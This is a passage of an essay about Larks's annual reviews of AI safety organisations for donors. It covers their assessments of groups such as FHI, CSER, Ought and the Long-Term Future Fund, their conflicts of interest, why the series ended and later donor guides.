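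In the same review, Larks cited a count by Riedel and Deibel that ranked GCRI second for citations of strategic and other non-technical work on AI safety from 2016 to 2020. This is some evidence that other researchers found GCRI more useful than its disappearance from the decision suggests. However, the count included the productive years that had led Larks to donate to GCRI. By 2021 GCRI was also spending $415,000, about three times its 2018 budget, so it was no longer the bargain Larks had first praised.

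Larks admired FHI's research in all three years but never had the budget figures to compare it with. In 2019 they called Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* an excellent paper. In Aschenbrenner's model, people get less from each extra purchase as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth can then reduce the total danger, because humanity gets through the risky period sooner. In 2020 Larks thought *The Precipice*, by FHI's Toby Ord, was probably now the best book on existential risk.

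FHI did not answer Larks's emails about donations in 2019. In 2020 it replied only after the review had come out, to say that it could not share financial information but would still appreciate donations. In 2021 it was under a temporary fundraising ban from Oxford University. Larks did not know the reason for the ban and complained that the silence made it very difficult to check FHI properly. FHI's research centre on AI governance left that year to become a separate organisation, GovAI, which disclosed reserves of about $3.5 million.

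Larks's opinion of CSER changed twice. In 2019 they found its research too unfocused to justify a donation for AI work. That year's papers included studies of animal feed, climate diplomacy and household debt after Japan's 2011 earthquake. In 2020 Larks thought CSER's focus and productivity had improved significantly. But in 2021 they agreed with another evaluator, Nuño Sempere, that many of its researchers were not really working on the long-term future.

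### New recipients

In 2019 Larks also planned to donate to Ought, which they had narrowly passed over the year before. Like CHAI, Ought offered a rare chance to fund technical safety work directly. It spent $1 million in 2019 and hoped to spend $2.5 million in 2020, but had only $1.8 million in hand. It then hired more slowly than planned, and by the end of 2020 was not seeking money from the public. Larks did not donate to AI Impacts in 2019, because they wanted to see the results of its larger projects first.

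The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had asked Larks to remove its section in 2018, became a likely recipient in 2020. BERI hires engineers and assistants for university research groups that would struggle to hire them through their own universities. Larks thought this could strengthen academic research, which has prestige and links to the mainstream, while keeping the money focused on existential risk. Larks's main worry was that BERI was close to a one-person operation, and they knew little about its new director. A donation to BERI also indirectly supported FHI, CHAI and CSER, so Larks could help FHI and CSER without giving to them directly.

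The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the remaining recipient in both years, and in 2021 Larks again seems to have favoured similar groups. One reader, writing in rot13 to protect the hidden decision, wished that Larks had also recommended a research organisation in case the LTFF, BERI and similar groups were not an option. The reader thought this would help large funders and the LTFF itself. The complaint is fair, because the review is meant to compare research organisations and someone still has to decide which researchers deserve the money.

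### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF collects money from individual donors and grants it to people and projects working on long-term risks, especially from AI. Larks had been sceptical of it before 2019 because the person who ran it could already direct far more money through Open Philanthropy, and because its grants were infrequent and mostly went to large organisations that donors could assess for themselves.

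By the end of 2019, four unpaid managers ran the fund and gave to a much wider range of projects, including many that an individual donor could not have reached. One manager, Oliver Habryka, published long explanations of the grants, which Larks admired for their openness. Larks was most enthusiastic about grants for individual research, events and online platforms, and more doubtful about paying people to improve their own skills. Larks did not agree with every grant, but planned to donate to the fund for the first time.

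Larks still objected that over a quarter of the money had gone to major organisations. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was to receive the most, $300,000. Larks argued that many donors can evaluate organisations that advertise for donations, and that they give to a fund because they want to reach smaller projects. Grants to large organisations are a mild "tax" on these donors, since the fund's managers may choose different organisations from the ones the donors would have picked.

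A reader of the 2020 review replied that they would not feel taxed if an established organisation could make the best use of their money, as long as a meaningful share went to projects they had never heard of. Both positions make sense, because donors use the fund for different reasons. Someone who lacks the time to compare organisations wants the managers to fund whatever they judge best. Larks had already compared them and was using the fund to reach small projects.

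The share going to large organisations then rose to more than a third in 2020, although the LTFF's managers had written that they wanted to concentrate on small projects and individuals. MIRI received $100,000 out of about $1.5 million. Larks had refused to fund MIRI directly, but some of their 2019 donation to the LTFF may have gone to MIRI.

In 2019 Larks hoped for more grants to doctoral students but knew of few practical ways for individual donors to provide them. The LTFF's largest grant of 2020 was $150,000 for a doctorate, and in 2021 it gave two doctoral students $250,000 each. It granted about $4.96 million in total in 2021, and Larks estimated that 85% of the money went to grants they would have made themselves.

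Larks's main criticism of the fund in 2021 was its lack of openness. The fund had made one anonymous grant in 2020, which Larks thought was probably good, and now let anyone apply anonymously. Larks understood why applicants might want privacy but thought donors needed to be able to check the managers' decisions. The website was also badly out of date. Its total for grants paid was missing about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million, and it did not mention several temporary managers. Larks had expected better now that the fund could pay its managers.

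The LTFF's managers had shown Larks drafts about recent grants and some of the applications that narrowly failed, so Larks's support for the fund rested partly on private information, as it had with GCRI in 2018. Larks also asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the LTFF was the clear winner. Some may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought that each could expect only a small share of any extra money and that most had answered honestly.

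### Conflicts of interest

The LTFF was the only grantmaker that Larks evaluated in 2019. Larks had conflicts of interest with the other two, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributed money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Larks listed some of the two grantmakers' grants but gave no opinion on how effective they were. Larks also did not assess Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, which pays for doctorates by students interested in the long-term effects of AI. These omissions probably mattered little to readers choosing where to donate, since Open Philanthropy was not asking the public for money and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already had a wealthy backer.

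Larks assessed the fellowship in 2020, disclosing an indirect connection to Open Philanthropy. They looked up the students chosen in 2018 and found that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020. Open Philanthropy said the fellowship was not meant only for safety research and was partly intended to build a community. In 2021 Larks checked the 2019 students, with similar results, and found little evidence that the fellows worked together. Publications are a narrow test of a programme for students early in their careers, but they are some evidence of whether it was producing safety researchers.

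In 2021 Larks wrote that they had accumulated many conflicts of interest, that another ethical obligation prevented them from disclosing every one individually, and that readers should assume a possible conflict with every organisation. They acknowledged having criticised other people for being lax about conflicts of interest. This time Larks evaluated the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that 75% of its $19.4 million in grants went to things Larks would have funded.

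A reader objected that donors learn nothing about any one organisation from a warning that covers them all, and suggested labelling each conflict as either mild or moderate to strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something like it in a draft. But the same obligation made it hard to reveal even that Larks had a conflict with a particular group. The warning was honest, but less useful to readers than the 2018 lists of where Larks did and did not have friends.

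Conflicts of interest were also hard to avoid in a field with one dominant funder. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $68.5 million to AI work in the year covered by the 2021 review. They noted that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had taken its money or might want to.

### Whether Ought was still working on alignment

Ought's early experiments on dividing hard questions into small steps had mixed results. People needed enormous numbers of sub-questions to build up answers this way, so Ought turned to the easier task of checking existing answers. In one experiment, participants checked arguments about film reviews step by step, and Larks did not find the reported accuracy very encouraging.

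By 2021 Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help with tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. A reader of that year's review thought Elicit looked "really cool" but could not see what it had to do with alignment.

One of Ought's co-founders replied that Elicit continued the earlier research with language models in place of human participants. Elicit divides a task into steps that people understand, instead of using an AI trained on the whole task from beginning to end. To answer a scientific question, it might suggest smaller questions, find relevant papers, answer each question from the papers' abstracts and combine the answers. The co-founder thought this might be a safer way to build powerful AI if it could keep up with systems trained on whole tasks, and Elicit was a way to test whether it could.

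The co-founder also argued that AI should become good at research and policy analysis as quickly as it becomes good at persuasion or at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks. People would then have better help deciding how to develop AI. Another commenter suggested that building a real product would show which theoretical worries matter in practice and which problems theorists have missed.

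The first argument answers the reader's question, because it connects Elicit to a safety idea that could fail a practical test. The second is weaker by Larks's standards, because a good research assistant can also help people make AI more powerful, and companies have their own reasons to build one. The 2021 review includes one Ought paper, a set of tests for how well language models classify real-world text, and Larks tagged it as capabilities research.

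### Whether to favour groups outside the Bay Area

Larks mildly preferred projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because funders were biased towards it. They also considered the area extremely expensive and badly run, and thought it attracted people who were strange in socially harmful ways, though they made a partial exception for those doing useful work at AI organisations. MIRI considered leaving the area in 2020, a move Larks expected to welcome, but decided to stay.

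A commenter on the 2021 review argued that Larks should look at results instead of relying on general complaints. The commenter suggested that donors compare similar organisations in different places, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or CHAI with groups at Oxford, and thought enough people had worked in both places to make the comparison informative. The commenter added that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies and was among the top five regions for scientific research.

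Larks doubted that such a comparison would work with so few organisations and such messy data. They also thought it would rarely matter. Location can help a donor guess at things that are hard to observe, but knowing where CHAI is based adds almost nothing once the donor has read its papers. Larks believed, without having checked, that they had given more to Bay Area organisations than to others.

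The commenter agreed with most of this but asked whether the past five years had changed what Larks would expect from a new organisation. A new organisation has no papers to read, so location might still matter when judging one. But Larks's point about funders doesn't depend on whether location affects productivity. If funders do overlook good projects outside the Bay Area, a small donor could achieve more by giving there, even if the average group is no better than one in the Bay Area.

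## How the reviews were received, why they ended and what followed

Readers praised the reviews, but Larks learned little about whether they changed anyone's donations. By 2022 Larks also thought that small donors could add little to what the large funders were doing, and stopped writing the reviews.

### Praise from readers

The 2018 review, in which Larks declined to fund MIRI, won the EA Forum Prize for December 2018 and $999. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the prize to encourage the kind of post it most wanted to see on the forum. Three moderators and three of the forum's most upvoted users chose the winners. CEA praised Larks for advising people on how to read such a long post, for hiding the conclusions, and for disclosing their standards and their connections with the organisations. These are good reasons to trust the review, but they don't show whether Larks picked the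 right charities.

Researchers used the reviews to find work they had missed. The editor of a newsletter on alignment research wrote that they looked forward to the review every year, and that the 2020 one starkly showed how much was going on beyond the technical papers the newsletter concentrated on. The editor recommended it to anyone who wanted to donate to an organisation working on alignment or existential risk.

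Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed Larks's series among six earlier overviews, but wrote that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment and why. Larks had mostly reviewed papers, whereas Thomas and Eli described each group's plan and said whether they expected it to work. For example, Larks had admired CHAI's papers for years, but Thomas doubted its central idea, a machine that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want. Thomas thought the hard part was getting a deep learning system to try to do what people want at all, and that CHAI's idea didn't help with that.

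### An objection to the research flywheel

One reader wrote a long essay in response to the 2020 review. They admired Larks for drawing conclusions about the whole field, which they thought much harder than summarising papers. They agreed that policy papers were rarely worth publishing and that few strategy papers taught them much. But they rejected Larks's idea of a research flywheel, in which good work attracts people who then do more good work.

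The essayist argued that growth usually makes important work harder. Programmers find it harder to write reliable code as a program gets longer, and employees find it harder to get anything important done as a company hires more people. Most people can't ignore the mess around them. The essayist accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to grow slowly and to aim for "depth", meaning technical work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI.

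Depth is hard to recognise, however. The essayist thought it was very difficult to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward, even with several years' hindsight, and Larks was trying to do so within months. The essayist had no better method to offer, and thought Larks was right to read the papers and judge them instead of counting them.

A commenter replied that it matters who the newcomers are. Some already care about the danger and lack only the skills. They will try to become safety researchers anyway, and will add more noise if nobody helps them. Others are skilled researchers who join because the field has become interesting and respectable, and they might divert it from the real problem. The commenter also doubted that noise does much harm, since people who do deep work often read little of what others write. The commenter considered the pressure to publish constantly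 a bigger obstacle.

The essayist answered that they would gladly help anyone who wanted to work on safety, and objected only to attracting people through incentives such as prestige. The two mostly agreed after that. The objection still applies to Larks, because the flywheel is supposed to recruit people largely through prestige. But the comparison with software is weaker, because a researcher can skip a bad paper more easily than a programmer can skip bad code that the program depends on. The commenter's point about publishing is more awkward for Larks, who judged organisations every December by the papers they had finished that year.

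### Little evidence of influence

In July 2023 the forum user Eevee (2023) asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why nobody did for the long-term future what GiveWell does for global health. Larks replied on 29 July that they had done a version of this for many years, until it became "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that they had never been sure how many people it was helping. The reviews got many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort, and Larks had few other sources of feedback.

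The scores on the EA Forum support the complaint. The 2021 review, which takes over an hour to read, has 176 points. A link Larks posted in November 2023 to news that OpenAI had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, has 133.

Another user asked whether any donors had said they benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them. Larks answered on 31 July that some had, sometimes years later, but generally without saying how much difference the reviews had made. The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Larks heard about it only long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

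The evidence that the reviews influenced donations consists of a few remarks to Larks, with no names or amounts. That doesn't show that the effect was small, because donors rarely tell a writer what persuaded them. GiveWiki, which later ranked AI safety projects, asked donors to register any gift that its ranking had influenced. It also reported that more than 50 donors, with over $700,000 between them, wanted to follow its recommendations. Those donors had only expressed an intention, but some small donors clearly wanted this kind of advice.

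### Why Larks stopped

Larks announced the end of the series on 30 August 2022 in a short note on the EA Forum, *Larks's Quick takes* (2022), in case someone else wanted to take over. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy and by then had many conflicts of interest. Larks had started the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

Their remaining reason was that large donors now funded the field much better than in 2016. Larks had in mind Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors. A small donor, they argued, faces one of three situations:

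- The donor gives to a large organisation that the big funders support. The gift then almost entirely replaces money the funders would have given, so it hardly matters which of these organisations the donor picks.
- The donor gives to a large organisation that the big funders have rejected. The funders have probably looked at it closely, so there is a high chance that the donor is wrong.
- The donor gives to a small organisation that the big funders have never heard of. This might be valuable, but Larks probably hasn't heard of it either and can't help.

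The argument depends a lot on how large funders behave. A gift to an organisation they support is replaceable only if they watch its other income and give less when that rises. The case of the rejected organisation assumes that they turned it down because its work was poor, but funders also reject organisations for other reasons. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy directed, later declined to fund some kinds of AI safety organisation at all, which left openings for other donors.

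Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated organisations in the field, suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, since so few people investigated the whole field in depth. He also thought the reviews could now do the most good by changing the minds of Open Philanthropy and FTX. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making many more decisions about the field. He added that Larks's time had probably become more valuable too.

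An assistant would have saved Larks time but not removed the conflicts of interest. Writing for large funders is a better idea. Larks refused to back MIRI's secret research in 2018, when Open Philanthropy was still funding MIRI, and MIRI gave up on that research two years later. One case proves little, but it shows that a careful outsider can reasonably disagree with a large funder. If Larks was right that small donors can't do much about such disagreements, large funders most need to hear about them.

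FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its grants stopped. In the July 2023 discussion, Gooen wrote that money had historically not been the main constraint on work for the long-term future, but that this was changing. Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, offered to pay Larks for the past reviews or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023. No new reviews followed. Larks had not given lack of money as a reason for stopping, and payment could not remove the conflicts of interest.

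### Larks and the organisations after 2021

Larks kept writing about AI, in shorter pieces and more often about policy. In March 2023 they argued that a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits it makes from AI, could make the race between AI developers worse. People usually propose such clauses as a way to share the benefits of AI, but Larks was concerned about how one would affect the chief executive's incentives. In January 2025 they proposed putting all the leading AI companies on a single schedule for training, testing and approving new models, with access to markets as the reward for complying. They hoped this would keep most of the economic benefits of competition while making the development of superintelligent AI relatively safe. The proposal was a considerable change from their view in 2016 that it was too early for governments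 to regulate AI.

In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and public communication, the opposite of the direction Larks had recommended. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Larks had once thought that outreach of this kind would probably do harm. FHI closed in April 2024, after Oxford University had restricted its fundraising and hiring for several years. CHAI still accepts donations, but according to *GiveWell for AI safety*, an attempt to evaluate charities for Manifund, it was not publicly seeking them.

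### Overviews of the research

The closest successor to Larks's literature reviews is an annual survey that began in 2023. Its compilers mentioned Larks's reviews and said that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. They referred donors to specialist funds such as the LTFF.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The team processed every alignment preprint, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter, and organized about 800 links. Most entries are research agendas, such as detecting whether a model is lying or using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. A newcomer can look up an idea, see who works on it and read the standing criticisms. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in almost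 all the topics covered.

Larks arranged papers by organisation because a donor has to give to an organisation. Sorting by agenda suits a researcher choosing what to work on, but it is less useful to a donor because one organisation may appear under many agendas. The survey also leaves out policy and strategy, which Larks covered. Coefficient Giving funds the survey and much of the field, so ranking organisations in it would have created a conflict of interest much like Larks's own.

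One reader, whose group had an entry in the review, found that three listed works had invented titles, although the links were correct, and that a listed critique did not exist. The reader suspected that a language model had made these errors. Asked separately about AI assistance, the team said that they had written the review entirely themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Larks's summaries could be wrong too, but a person who has read a paper is unlikely to invent its title. The team are considering a version updated continuously instead of once a year.

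### New guides for donors

Nobody has built an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates of how much a donation to each charity would lower the risk of extinction, and noted that Larks had given no concrete measures of impact. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, explained that part of the difficulty is that GiveWell can rely on studies that took eight years, while an approach to AI safety may go out of fashion in a few. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates. Chen added that evaluators need thick skin to publish criticism in such a close-knit field, and that large grantmakers gain little by publishing their own analyses.

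Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, had given examples of such estimates in the 2023 discussion. Larsen used microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. A campaign with a 4% chance of passing a law on training advanced AI would be worth 400 microdooms if the law cut the risk by one percentage point. Larsen put a year of research by an average graduate of a training programme at fewer than two microdooms, assuming that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs.

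Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and believed that ten hours' work on each could greatly improve them. A commenter thought a final number would mislead donors who did not know the field well. The campaign estimate supports this concern, because Larsen admitted that a badly designed law could raise the risk, so the estimate could be wrong even about whether the campaign would help or harm. Still, Larsen's readers can find the exact assumption they disagree with, whereas Larks's readers often had to guess how Larks had weighed a year's papers against a budget.

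More recent tools estimate something easier, such as the chance that outsiders will take up a group's work. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the forecasting company FutureSearch used an AI forecaster that it sells to assess 18 funding proposals in 2026, comparing the chance of uptake with and without a donation. The forecaster estimated that $1 million would raise the chance of ControlAI, a campaign group, getting 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements from 39% to 70%. For Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, it estimated that full funding would raise the chance of other safety groups using its methods only from 46% to 49%. The comparison is relevant to replaceability, one of Larks's main concerns, but it measures uptake and not safety. The targets also differ too much for a donor to rank the groups by these numbers.

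The closest thing to Larks's old service has also come from one person. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reviewed organisations one by one for donors, drawing on three rounds as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Mowshowitz had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, which is evidence against Larks's view that small donors had little left to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, had no time to update the guide and offered a shorter list of top picks. Larks had also found that one busy person can't easily keep up with the whole field every year.

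Larks's other difficulty was finding small organisations that the big funders didn't know. *GiveWell for AI safety* credits Larks, among others, with raising the worry that projects still looking for money may be the ones that experts have turned down. It also describes a counterexample, in which donors on Manifund gave Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it. Larks's method could not have recommended that first grant, because Timaeus did not yet have a record.

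In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) described a public database meant to make such projects easier to find. Each organisation or researcher gets a profile and can add its runway, its fundraising goals and the status of its applications elsewhere. Larks had collected some of this information by email once a year, and it was soon out of date. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons. Brooks said that anyone who asked could stay out of the database, so it may omit groups that would rather not be compared, as Larks's reviews did after FHI and BERI left. The team had not decided how to handle negative comments.

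The site opened its first grant round in June 2026, offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026) explained in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that most of each application was public and that the most useful commenters would get money to distribute. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, was one of the three reviewers. A commenter worried that reviewers would follow the first opinions posted or the best-known names, and suggested collecting their views privately before any discussion. Larks had used rot13 for much the same purpose. Brooks replied to the commenter that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

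Larks's argument about small donors may soon matter less, because many new donors will have large sums to give but little experience. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that many employees will become millionaires. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities in other fields, such as global health and animal welfare, also hope for some of the money. But an employee with a few million dollars for AI safety could support a whole small organisation, and would have to assess it without a large funder's staff.
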